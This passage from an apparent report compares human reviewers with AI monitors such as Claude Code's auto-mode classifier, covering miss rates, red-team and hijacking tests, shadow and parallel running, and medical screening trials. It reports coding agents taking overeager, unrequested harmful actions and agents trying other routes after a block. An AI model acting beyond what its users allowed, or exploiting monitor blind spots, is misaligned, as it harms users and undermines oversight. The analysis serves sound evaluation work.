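Anthropic's evidence from real use has a different weakness. It comes only from sessions in May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, on accounts that had opted in to such analysis. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, at the level of deleting rows from a live database or worse, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions. The rate was higher with manual approval at every level of severity that Anthropic tested.

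However, users chose their own mode. If they followed Anthropic's advice from March to keep careful human review for high-stakes infrastructure, manual sessions included more work that could cause serious harm, and would have contained more such harm even if review was equally good in both modes. The flagging could also distort the result. For example, if a blocked attempt was enough to get an otherwise harmless auto mode session flagged, the percentage for auto mode would fall without any change in the harm done. The 6.3% and 2.4% are consistent with the tester study but would not be convincing without it.

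Anthropic's earlier evaluation, in which the classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, looks less favourable to auto mode. With so few cases, that result is statistically consistent with the 11% that the classifier missed in August. The source of the cases matters more, because Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. So people reviewing their own agents' work had correctly stopped some of these actions, while the classifier would have let about nine of the 52 through. The set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, so it can't be used to calculate a human catch rate.

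Those employees knew what they had meant by their instructions, information that neither the classifier nor a paid tester has. This is a real user's main advantage, and it helps most with overeager actions, because judging them depends on what the user agreed to. It helps least with clearly dangerous commands like those the August study tested people on, which are bad whatever the user meant.

### Outside tests of the classifier

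*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an early outside test, gave auto mode 128 requests with clear goals but unclear limits on what was permitted, and examined 253 resulting actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of the 253 actions never reached the classifier. The classifier missed 70% of the actions it reviewed that went too far, and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

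Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous tasks, and they ran the test in April, before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Their result shouldn't be read as the miss rate in ordinary use, but it suggests that the classifier has trouble judging how far a user's consent extends, a weakness Anthropic also found. Auto mode's 19% catch rate on these tasks is uncomfortably close to the testers' 13.6%, although the cases are too different to show which is better. A fair comparison would need users to review their own agents' actions on tasks like these.

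The companies that Anthropic hired for the August announcement found fewer misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and Anthropic used some of the successful ones to improve it. The miss rate across all the cases, including a set that Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, tried 720 times to hijack agents running in auto mode and never succeeded. With Codex and Auto-review, 5.83% of the attempts succeeded.

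The zero is weaker evidence about the classifier than it looks, because Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all of the attempts by themselves. With no permission checks, only 0.09% succeeded. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, welcomed the result but asked for "more independent confirmation".

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested coding agents on 682 tasks that could easily end in harm. Harm occurred in 19.7% of tasks with no approval step and 14.8% with auto mode, a reduction of only a quarter. The share of tasks completed safely also fell, from 57% to 44%. But the experiment used models from companies other than Anthropic for both the agent and the classifier, and the runs without approval used different agent software. It is therefore a better test of auto mode's design than of the product Anthropic ships. One explanation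 the paper gives for the remaining harm is that the text of a command often doesn't reveal its effects, which would also handicap a person reading the same text.

None of these outside tests compared people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands, so Anthropic's claim that auto mode outperforms people still rests mainly on its own study. The finding that people miss a lot has broader support, although Yan's result suggests that how much they miss varies greatly with the conditions.

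### The average reviewer and the careful one

A low average can hide some very good reviewers. If one reviewer in ten catches 90% of dangerous commands, the other nine need to catch only about 5% each for the average to be 13.6%. If all ten then switch to a classifier that catches 83%, as Anthropic's did in March, misses per 100 dangerous commands fall from about 95 to 17 for each of the nine, but rise from 10 to 17 for the careful reviewer. The switch greatly reduces misses overall, but the careful reviewer may well be the person the company trusts with its most important systems.

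Anthropic's study can't show whether some people reliably notice dangerous commands. Each tester saw only one, so the 13.6% detection rate could come from a few people who nearly always notice or from many who occasionally do. To tell which, researchers would need to show each person several planted commands.

It is also hard to tell from developers' other habits who reviews agent actions carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that 64% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, the figure was 61%, not reliably different from the 67% among everyone else. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices involving agents were more likely to approve actions without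 close review than those who did not (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. However, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several of the riskier types of action without close review, including destructive commands.

These are self-reports from a sample that the researchers didn't intend to be representative. They also measure how closely people say they look, and people can look closely and still miss the problem. But they give little reason to assume that a conscientious programmer will also be a conscientious approver.

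In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, the 65 developers whose systems could cause physical, medical or operational harm reported more approval without close review than the others did, for six of the seven types of action. Some people do check more when the stakes are high. An engineer at the software company Gusto told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode when a session touches production infrastructure and verifies each action by hand, because a mistake could be catastrophic. A company that keeps people in charge of its riskiest changes should therefore test those people, for instance with harmless planted prompts, before it assumes that they do better than the classifier.

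## Shadow mode: running the AI monitor without acting on it

Before an organisation lets an AI monitor decide anything, it can run the monitor in shadow mode alongside its human reviewers and compare both sets of verdicts with the correct ones. The reviewers don't see the monitor's verdicts, so they should work as they always have, and the organisation can measure their catch rate as well as the monitor's.

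### Setting up a shadow run

Suppose a company wants to know whether an AI monitor could take over from the people who approve its coding agents' commands. A sound shadow run has six parts:

1. Live inputs: the monitor receives each command when the human reviewer does, with whatever gaps and delays occur in practice.
2. Hidden verdicts: the software stores the monitor's verdicts where the reviewers can't see them.
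3. A frozen version: nobody changes the model, its instructions or its threshold (the score above which it flags a case) during the run.
4. Independent truth: somebody establishes which commands were harmful without relying on the monitor's verdict or the reviewer's.
5. Subgroups: the company calculates results separately for different kinds of case, such as database commands and file edits.
6. A pass mark: before seeing any results, the company writes down the miss rate and false-alarm rate it will accept, and how many confirmed harmful cases it needs.

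Running the monitor silently on live inputs can reveal practical problems as well as errors of judgement. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* lists several, including data that arrives late or not at all and more alerts than staff could handle. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* adds that the silent run should count how often the model is run on patients it does not support.

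Establishing the truth independently is usually the hardest part, and many studies don't do it. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation at the root tips of teeth. In 33 of them, the AI was judged against a person's reading of the same image. In two studies of human jaws that checked against tissue samples, people reading ordinary X-rays caught only 16% to 38% of the inflammation. An AI that always agreed with such readers would score 100% when judged against them, yet miss most of the inflammation.

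The criteria for going live have to be set before anyone reads the shadow data, because the people who build a monitor usually want it to pass. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, Wu (2026), an independent researcher, set them in advance for a monitor that checks an agent system's messages to users for internal errors that the system has turned into plausible but false text. The first shadow run exposed a systematic false alarm, which Wu corrected, and the next 26 days were clean. The monitor then went live and raised no alarms in 12 days. Under the rules set beforehand, Wu reported the share of correct alarms as undefined and did not count the lack of alarms as a success.

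That was wise, because in offline tests Wu's monitor had caught all six examples of failures it was built to recognise but none of the four unfamiliar ones. A month without alerts could mean that nothing went wrong, or that the monitor missed an unfamiliar kind of failure.

### The model that flagged every kidney

*The silent trial* is still one of the clearest demonstrations of what shadow mode can reveal. A team at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto had built a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with hydronephrosis would need surgery. In hydronephrosis, a kidney swells because urine drains poorly, and many cases resolve without treatment.

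The team measured the model mainly by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen harmful case (here, a kidney that needed surgery) higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives 1.0 and guessing gives 0.5. On old images held back for testing, the model's AUC was 0.90. It caught 92% of the kidneys that needed surgery and wrongly flagged 31% of the others.

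From August to December 2020, researchers ran the model on new patients while clinicians, who could not see its predictions, treated them as usual. The AUC fell to 0.50. The model flagged every image, so its catch rate and false-alarm rate were both 100%. A team that looked only at the catch rate would have thought the model had improved.

The researchers first suspected a change in the patients. The new infants were younger, averaging 35 weeks against 61, and the balance between left and right kidneys had changed. But giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the team saved the new images as JPEGs before feeding them in, the AUC rose to 0.85.

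The team had found and fixed the fault using those same images, so the 0.85 was weak evidence that the repair would last. They retrained the model with the new data included and ran a second silent trial on later patients. The AUC was 0.91 and the catch rate 97%, but the false-alarm rate was 46%, well above the 31% in the original test.

Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an intervention*, point out that comparing the old and new data first could have saved the team time and resources. That seems right for the file format, which anyone could have checked in minutes. But someone would have had to think of checking it, and the team's first repair dealt with age and side instead. A shadow run can expose a fault that nobody has thought to check for.

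The trial counted a kidney as needing surgery if a surgeon operated, which also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. Some subgroups were also very small, yet the team took a catch rate above 90% in every subgroup as support for the model's safety. The second trial included only six images of girls' kidneys that needed surgery. The model caught all six, which is compatible with a true miss rate of almost 40%. For children with swelling in both kidneys, the reported 100% catch rate comes from a single image.

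### Chest X-rays in Greater Manchester

A much larger shadow run took place in seven National Health Service trusts in Greater Manchester in June and July 2024. The AI system checks chest X-rays for 124 kinds of abnormality, and the hospitals had to choose which ones should move an X-ray up the reading queue. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* compares three choices on 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by family doctors.

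| Abnormalities that trigger priority | Known cancers caught | Live X-rays moved up the queue |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 90.8% | 10.8% |
| 32 (chosen) | 95.9% | 21.6% |
| 41 | 97.3% | 37.9% |

Only the last column comes from the shadow run. Two months was too short to learn which of the live patients had cancer, so the evaluators calculated the catch rate from 1,282 older X-rays of patients with confirmed lung cancer. They assumed that 1% of the live X-rays showed a detectable cancer. The six missed cancers reported among the live patients were therefore calculated rather than observed.

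The older X-rays also came only from patients whose original report had noted an abnormality that needed follow-up. So the 95.9% is a catch rate for cancers where people had already seen something wrong. It doesn't measure how often the system would catch cancers that radiologists overlook.

The evaluation also gives a negative predictive value of 99.95%, which is the share of unflagged X-rays that are free of detectable cancer. A high value does not by itself show that the system detects cancer well. If 1% of X-rays show cancer, a system that never flagged anything would score 99%.

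The Manchester run's 13,802 live X-rays were still plenty for its purpose, which was to choose a configuration and predict the workload. People would continue to read every X-ray, so an AI error would delay a diagnosis but not remove the human check. The evaluators call the figures "indicative rather than definitive". The 95.9% would become a problem if another hospital cited it as a reason to stop reading the unflagged X-rays.

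Hospitals still have no formal guidelines on what a shadow run must include, and the quality of the runs varies. In Adelaide University's announcement of the 2026 scoping review of silent trials, corresponding author Lana Tikhomirov says that some trials focused on measures with no clinical use, while others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) draw on a separate review to describe silent trials as useful but not yet standardised.

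### How many cases it takes

Suppose an organisation wants to show that its AI monitor misses at most 1% of harmful cases. If the true miss rate were exactly 1%, the probability of catching all of *n* harmful cases would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at *n* = 299. The organisation therefore needs about 300 confirmed harmful cases with no misses to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is at most 1%. More generally, if the monitor misses none of *n* harmful cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*.

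Harmful cases are rare, so the organisation has to go through many more live cases than the number of harmful ones it needs. At a base rate of 5 in 1,000, about 60,000 cases contain 300 harmful ones. The table gives the figures for three pass marks and for a run in which the monitor misses one case.

| Highest acceptable miss rate | Harmful cases needed, no misses | Harmful cases needed, one miss | Live cases needed, no misses | Live cases needed, one miss |
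|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 5,800 | 9,200 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 11,800 | 18,600 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 59,800 | 94,600 |

A monitor with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the limit, still has a 78% chance of failing this test by missing at least one of the 300 harmful cases. The organisation could plan a longer run that allows a few misses, but it has to decide this beforehand. If it extends the run after each miss until the results look acceptable, a bad monitor gets several chances to pass.

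The calculation also assumes that the 300 cases are independent. Three hundred attempts by an agent to run the same dangerous command are closer to one case than to 300. Similarly, in the second hydronephrosis trial, the 75 images of kidneys that needed surgery came from only 28 children. The 300 cases also support a claim only about the average across all cases. An organisation that wants the same assurance for each of five subgroups needs about 300 harmful cases in each, or 300,000 live cases if the subgroups are equally common.

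Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, required most studies in their review to include at least 10,000 screens or 100 cancers. At a typical base rate of 0.5%, 10,000 screens contain about 50 cancers, which they consider enough to estimate a programme's detection rate. A sample of 50 is much less informative about misses, because an AI monitor that caught all 50 could still have a true miss rate of almost 6%.

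Large organisations can often collect enough cases. At the Manchester rate of about 6,900 X-rays a month, and assuming 1% show cancer, a little over four months of X-rays would include 300 cancers, but finding out which X-rays show them is much harder.

### The trouble with checking only flagged cases

Checking whether a case is really a problem takes a lot of work, so organisations tend to check the cases they already suspect. This makes an AI monitor look better than it is, a problem statisticians call verification bias.

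Cronin and Vickers (2008) give a worked example in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*. A scan flags 100 of 500 patients as abnormal. Of these, 75 have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 50. Only 40 of the 400 unflagged patients have a biopsy, which finds the disease in 5.

Among the patients who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of the 55 with the disease, or 91%. But the 5 it missed came from only a tenth of the unflagged group, so the whole group probably contains about 50 diseased patients. Scaling up the flagged group in the same way gives about 67, so the scan catches about 67 of 117, or 57%. If nobody had checked any unflagged patients, the measured catch rate would have been 100% however bad the scan was.

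The correction is right on average but very unstable. If the biopsies had found one diseased patient among the 40 instead of five, the corrected catch rate would have been 87%, and if they had found none, it would have been 100%. Cronin and Vickers also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected catch rate of 100% because the checks had found no misses. A single miss would have cut that rate to 70%.

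In shadow mode, nobody sees the AI monitor's verdicts, so people follow up only the cases they flagged themselves. Suppose there are 100 harmful cases and people catch 60. The monitor catches 50 of those 60 and another 20 that people missed, so its true catch rate is 70%. Measured only against what people found, its catch rate appears to be 83%, and the 20 extra catches look like false alarms. The Manchester evaluators note that some of the apparent false alarms in their evaluation may be cancers that nobody had yet diagnosed.

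Joshi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with AI that looks for structural heart disease in electrocardiograms, which are cheap recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Whether a patient has the disease is known only if they also had a heart ultrasound, and doctors don't order those at random. Results from these patients may therefore not apply to everyone else, the people a screening tool is supposed to help.

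The remedy is to check a random sample of the cases that nobody flagged, but when harmful cases are rare, even a large sample may contain no misses. Suppose 50 of 10,000 cases are harmful, and the monitor catches 45 of them with a false-alarm rate of 5%. The five misses are among roughly 9,460 unflagged cases, and a random sample of 1,000 of those cases will probably include none of the five. By the 3/*n* rule, finding none is compatible with about 28 misses among all the unflagged cases, and so with a catch rate as low as 61%.

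Organisations can get around this by testing the monitor on known harmful cases, as in Manchester, or on ones they plant, as Anthropic did when it tested people and its classifier on the same commands. Both methods give a known number of harmful cases, but they leave out kinds of harm that nobody has found or imagined, so even a small random sample is still worth taking.

### What a shadow run leaves out

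Hiding the verdicts keeps the comparison clean, but it also prevents anyone from learning how people behave once they can see them. In the earlier example of a partial handover, people's catch rate fell from 60% to 40% after the AI monitor took half the cases. A shadow run beforehand would have shown 60% throughout. Even if it had measured the monitor perfectly, it would have missed this drop, which caused most of the extra harm. *High Time for Pathology AI* makes the same point about benefits, saying that a silent run can suggest that AI would save pathologists time but can't directly establish that it does.

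A live monitor also affects the system it oversees. When Claude Code's classifier blocks a command, the agent tries something else, which may be safer or may be a new problem. In shadow mode the first command goes ahead, so the run can test the monitor's first objection but not what would have happened after a block. People adapt as well. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway to AI models where new controls first run on real traffic without blocking anything, while users can see their own usage. This is fairer to users than a sudden block, but some may change their habits before enforcement starts, whereas with fully hidden verdicts they can only do so afterwards.

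Going live also makes the AI monitor's performance harder to measure later. If the monitor warns of a danger and someone prevents it, the harm never occurs and the warning can look like a false alarm. El Arab and colleagues cite a study in which this kind of feedback made successful models appear to get worse. The shadow run may be the last chance to measure the monitor on outcomes it has not influenced, so its records are worth keeping.

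The results also apply only to the version that ran. The Toronto team retrained its model and went back to silent testing, but few organisations will collect another 60,000 cases each time a supplier updates a model. An organisation can instead replay its stored cases through the new version, which takes little time and shows whether it misses things the old one caught. Replaying can't show how the new version handles cases unlike the stored ones. This limit matters a lot for coding agents, because the agent under review changes as often as the monitor does.

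The switch from shadow to live can also go wrong. Wu found that the monitor's connection for live use had, at one stage, silently done nothing. A team in that position would believe its AI monitor was working when the monitor's verdicts still had no effect.

### Whether shadow mode is free of risk

The Manchester evaluation says that its shadow mode "posed no risks to patient safety". The radiologists read every X-ray as before and never saw the AI's output, so it could not mislead them. A shadow run under these conditions can't lower the catch rate, which is a large advantage over every later step of a handover.

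But hiding the monitor's correct warnings lets preventable harm go ahead. If people catch 60 of 100 harmful events a month and the monitor catches 90, then at least 30 events each month go ahead even though the monitor flagged them. People would have missed these events without the monitor too, so shadow mode does not cause them, but the organisation holds a record that it could have used to prevent them. In Manchester the evaluators anonymised the data before analysing it, which protects privacy but would make it difficult to trace a patient whose cancer only the AI had spotted.

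The organisation can agree in advance that an independent person will promptly review the most serious alarms and step in where needed. The monitor's output will then no longer be hidden in a few cases, which the organisation can count and report separately. This is probably worth doing wherever a single miss could be catastrophic, but it is harder to justify for a monitor that raises thousands of false alarms.

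The software also brings smaller risks, because a shadow monitor needs access to live data and can interfere with the systems around it. Wu counted ten silent failures by the monitor during its development, including one in which it contaminated its own evidence file. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* says that studies at this stage typically still need an ethics review, checks for bias between groups of patients, and a formal decision on whether the system counts as a medical device. The Manchester run went ahead as a service evaluation, without formal ethical approval.

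Melissa McCradden, a co-author of the scoping review who wants silent trials to become mandatory, calls them "low-risk", which is more accurate than "no risks". The most likely harm comes later, if managers treat a short, uneventful run as proof that the monitor is reliable. A month in which the monitor missed none of 10 confirmed harmful cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 26%, and managers who assume the rate is zero create a belief gap before the handover begins.

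## Parallel running: people and AI reviewing the same cases

In parallel running, people and the AI monitor review the same live cases, as in shadow mode, but either verdict can affect the outcome. The organisation therefore needs a rule for cases where the verdicts differ, and this rule can matter as much as the quality of the reviewers.

### Rules for disagreements

Suppose people miss 40% of harmful cases and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones, while the AI monitor misses 20% and wrongly flags 5%. Suppose also that their errors are unrelated. The organisation has three main options:

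- Either can stop: one flag is enough to stop a case.
- Both must agree: a case goes ahead unless both reviewers flag it.
- A third decides: when the two disagree, another reviewer settles the case.

The table assumes that the third reviewer stops three-quarters of the disputed harmful cases and one in ten of the disputed harmless ones.

| | Harmful cases missed | Harmless cases stopped |
|---|---|---|
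| People alone | 40% | 2% |
| AI monitor alone | 20% | 5% |
| Either can stop | 8% | 6.9% |
| Both must agree | 52% | 0.1% |
| A third decides | 19% | 0.8% |

If both must agree before a case is stopped, the pair misses more harmful cases than people did alone, so adding even a good AI monitor under this rule would create a performance gap. The rule makes sense only where wrongly stopping a case does more damage than missing a harmful one. A third reviewer can settle disagreements, but this creates a lot of work. If 100 of 10,000 cases are harmful, about 717 cases go to the third reviewer, and only 44 of those are harmful.

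Breast screening is a real test of this arrangement, because two people usually read each mammogram and a further review settles disagreements. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) compared two human readers with one human reader plus Google's AI system, using old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centres. Pairs of readers then settled the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. The catch rates look low because the researchers counted every cancer found within 39 months, including many that nobody had caught at the original screening.

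| | Catch rate if either can recall | False-alarm rate if either can recall | Catch rate after arbitration | False-alarm rate after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 55.7% | 8.7% | 48.0% | 3.5% |
| One person and AI | 65.4% | 11.8% | 49.2% | 3.2% |

Arbitration removed most of the false alarms, but it also reduced the AI pair's advantage in catch rate from almost ten percentage points to about one. The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer or later developed it. Not all of these were plain mistakes, because among the 84 women for whom experts had marked the cancer's location, the AI had marked the wrong place in 36. It had marked the cancer and nothing else in only 24.

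The AI also disagreed with people more often than people disagreed with each other. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. At the other, which arbitrated every proposed recall, they rose from 2,558 to 3,125. Warren and colleagues still estimated that readers would spend 36% to 44% less time overall, because the AI had replaced one of them. An organisation running people and AI in parallel has to settle the extra disagreements but doesn't save that time.

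Some of the extra work can be quick. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, a live AI system acted as an additional reader and sent 1,345 more cases for human review. About 90% of these took no longer than a routine reading. The reviewers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. A stricter threshold would have sent 896 cases and found 10 cancers, so finding the eleventh required 449 extra reviews. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed case does and how else the reviewers could use their time.

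### When both reviewers miss the same case

The 8% in the first table depends on the assumption that the two reviewers' errors are unrelated. In general,

joint miss rate = people's miss rate × AI monitor's miss rate + covariance.

The covariance is how much more often people and the AI monitor both miss a harmful case than they would if their errors were unrelated. If people miss 40% of harmful cases and the monitor misses 20%, unrelated errors give a joint miss rate of 8%. If people also miss every case that the monitor misses, the joint rate is 20% and the covariance is 12 percentage points. Human review then catches nothing that the monitor misses, even though people catch 60% of harmful cases on their own.

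People and an AI monitor can tend to miss the same cases even if they never influence each other. Suppose half the harmful cases are easy and half are hard. People miss 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and the monitor misses 2% and 38%. Overall, people miss 40% and the monitor misses 20%, so both would miss 8% if their errors were independent. But if their errors are independent only within each group, both miss 0.2% of the easy cases and 26.6% of the hard ones, which is 13.4% overall.

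In Anthropic's coding study, 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands got past both the testers and the classifier. The testers missed so many commands that about 100 would have got past both even if the errors had been unrelated. The number could not have exceeded 116, the total that the classifier missed, so any excess over 100 had to be small.

A Danish comparison shows a much larger overlap. Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023), in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, ran an AI system on 249,402 old screenings from the Region of Southern Denmark. They set its threshold so that its false-alarm rate matched that of the first radiologist to read each mammogram. The AI caught 1,273 of 2,033 cancers and the first readers caught 1,291, a difference that chance could easily explain.

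The AI and the first reader disagreed on 23% of the cancers, with one catching the cancer and the other missing it. The AI caught 117 of the 558 interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after a screening that looked normal, while first readers caught 39. First readers caught more of the cancers found by screening, 1,252 against the AI's 1,156, but they had a built-in advantage because a cancer counted as found by screening only if radiologists had recalled the woman.

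Adding a second reviewer with different strengths helped, but much less than multiplying the miss rates of the AI and the radiologists would predict. The published figures imply that both missed about 517 cancers, compared with about 277 if their errors had been unrelated. Together they caught about 75% of cancers, rather than the predicted 86%.

Some of the shared misses were probably unavoidable, because a cancer can grow after the screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, the tenth of examinations that the AI rated most suspicious included 92.8% of the cancers found at screening but only 38.2% of the interval cancers. The AI did much worse on the cancers that people had missed, which may have been hard to see or not yet visible.

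### Estimating what both reviewers missed

Nobody knows how many harmful live cases both reviewers missed. Capture-recapture is a method for estimating this number from the cases they caught. Ecologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, return them to the lake and see what share of a later catch has marks. If a tenth of the later catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about a tenth of all the fish.

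For two reviewers A and B, the estimate is

total harmful cases = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both.

In the coding study, the testers caught 143 commands, the classifier caught 937, and both caught 137. This gives an estimate of 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands in total. Together the testers and the classifier caught 943 different commands, so the estimate implies that both missed 35. In fact there were 1,053 dangerous commands, and both missed 110. A company relying on the estimate would have underestimated the number of commands that got past both reviewers by more than two-thirds.

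The error comes from shared blind spots. The classifier caught 96% of the commands the testers caught but only 89% overall, probably because the ones the testers caught were easier to recognise than the rest. Capture-recapture treats the commands one reviewer caught as a fair sample of all of them, so it overestimates the share that each reviewer catches. If the reviewers tended to catch different cases, it would overestimate the total number of cases.

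The estimate was also fragile. The estimated number missed by both is (caught only by A × caught only by B) / caught by both, which here is 6 × 800 / 137. If the testers had caught 12 commands instead of six that the classifier missed, the estimate would have doubled to about 70.

Capture-recapture does even worse on the Danish data. It estimates a total of about 1,570 cancers, including about 50 that both readers missed. The true total was 2,033, and both readers missed roughly ten times as many as estimated. An organisation can reasonably treat the estimate as a minimum when it expects the same cases to be hard for both reviewers, but the estimate can't show that few cases were missed. Showing that requires cases with known answers, long follow-up, or a careful recheck of cases that neither reviewer flagged.

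### Two radiologists and an AI in Stockholm

The ScreenTrustCAD trial ran people and AI in parallel on 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital between April 2021 and June 2022. As Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*, describe it, the trial worked as follows:

1. Two radiologists and the AI read each mammogram without seeing one another's verdicts.
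2. If any of the three flagged it, two radiologists discussed the case with the AI's score and markings in front of them.
3. They decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.
4. If suspicion remained after more imaging, a biopsy settled whether she had cancer.

Because any reader could send a case to the discussion, the researchers could work out afterwards what each combination of readers would have found.

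| Readers | Sent to discussion | Recalled | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 | 1,629 | 250 | – |
| One radiologist and AI | 4,972 | 1,556 | 261 | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) |
| AI alone | 3,162 | 861 | 246 | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) |
| Two radiologists and AI | 6,002 | 1,716 | 269 | 1.08 (1.04–1.11) |

The trial tested for non-inferiority, meaning that a new arrangement is not worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen beforehand. The researchers set the margin at 15% because an earlier study had found that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists caught 15% fewer cancers than the most sensitive quarter. This margin was generous, since a result would have passed even if the data were compatible with a loss of 37 of the 250 cancers. The results were much better than the test required. Even AI alone was unlikely to have found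 more than about 7% fewer cancers than two radiologists.

Radiologists made every recall decision, so the AI-alone row doesn't describe a screening programme without people. AI alone would have missed 23 cancers that the radiologists flagged and found 19 that they didn't. It would have found 187 invasive cancers, compared with the two radiologists' 195, though this difference could be due to chance.

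The people in the discussion also treated flags differently depending on who had raised them. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025) covers 54,991 women from the trial. The discussion led to a recall in 14.2% of the cases that only one radiologist had flagged and 4.6% of those that only the AI had flagged. Yet 19 of the 86 women recalled after an AI flag had cancer, compared with nine of the 263 recalled after a radiologist's flag.

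This comparison makes the radiologists' flags look worse than they were, because selecting the AI's flags more strictly for recall would raise the share of recalled women who had cancer. Cancers found per flag is a fairer measure. The AI's solo flags led to 19 cancers from 1,886 cases and the radiologists' to nine from 1,858, so the AI's rate was still about twice as high. In the discussion, people may also have dismissed some cancers that only the AI had spotted. According to the 2023 paper, knowing that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious may have made them more likely to dismiss the AI's flags.

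Nobody investigated the women whom all three readers cleared, so the trial could not measure the true share of cancers that any combination of readers caught. A capture-recapture estimate, using the 227 cancers that both the AI and the radiologists flagged, would suggest that all the readers together missed only about two. That is hard to believe, because ordinary double reading missed 26% of cancers in the Danish data. The Stockholm team planned a 23-month follow-up to find cancers that emerged later.

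### Whether a second checker makes the first less careful

People may put in less effort when they know someone else is checking too. Psychologists call this social loafing. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, argues mathematically that adding checkers can make a system less reliable, because each may leave the work to the others.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) reports an experiment close to parallel running, in which people monitored an automated system alone or with a partner. Those who shared the job and expected only the team's result to count individually found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and even their combined results were no better than one person's. When participants expected individual feedback, this loss disappeared and teams did better than people working alone.

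The results differ when people check one after another. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had volunteers search 320 simulated mammograms for the letter E. In the first of two experiments, some worked alone and others believed they were the first or second inspector in a team. Neither inspector could see the other's marks. Those in teams searched as long as those working alone and covered as much of each image. Teams found 71% of the targets, compared with 40% for people working alone.

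In the second experiment, second inspectors could see the first inspector's marks. They spent significantly less time searching than first inspectors but found a similar number of targets. The teams still did better than people working alone. The experiments used small groups of volunteers looking for letters, so they could easily have missed a modest loss of effort. Cymek also describes an earlier test in which inspectors looked for flaws in images of a copper part. Those who expected a second inspection found as many as those who worked alone.

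So there is some evidence that seeing an earlier verdict makes the second checker look less, and weaker evidence that a later check makes the first checker careless. Hospital medication checks fit this pattern. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* reports that observed nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second, and these checks did not significantly reduce errors.

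People sometimes reject an AI's earlier verdict, however. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) showed four radiologists the marks of a first reader, either an AI or another radiologist. The odds that they corrected a wrong first reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI, mainly because they rejected its false alarms. Telling them whether the first reader was an AI or a person raised the share of errors they corrected from 14% to 19%. But across all the readings, they caught only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed.

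An organisation can avoid much of this problem by hiding each verdict until both reviewers have recorded theirs. It should also give people feedback on their own results, not just the team's. People will still know that an AI monitor is running and may relax, so the organisation needs to measure their catch rate throughout.

How much it matters if people relax depends on how much the AI monitor catches. Suppose people working alone caught 60%, and either reviewer can now stop a case. If the monitor catches 80%, the pair does better than people did alone, even if the people stop looking altogether. If the monitor catches only 30% and the errors are unrelated, the pair does worse than people did alone once people's catch rate falls below 43%. A fall of a quarter, like the one in the 2018 experiment, would bring it down to 45%, just above that threshold. Parallel running therefore usually protects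 against a performance gap, but a weak monitor that people trust too much can still create one.

### When to stop running both

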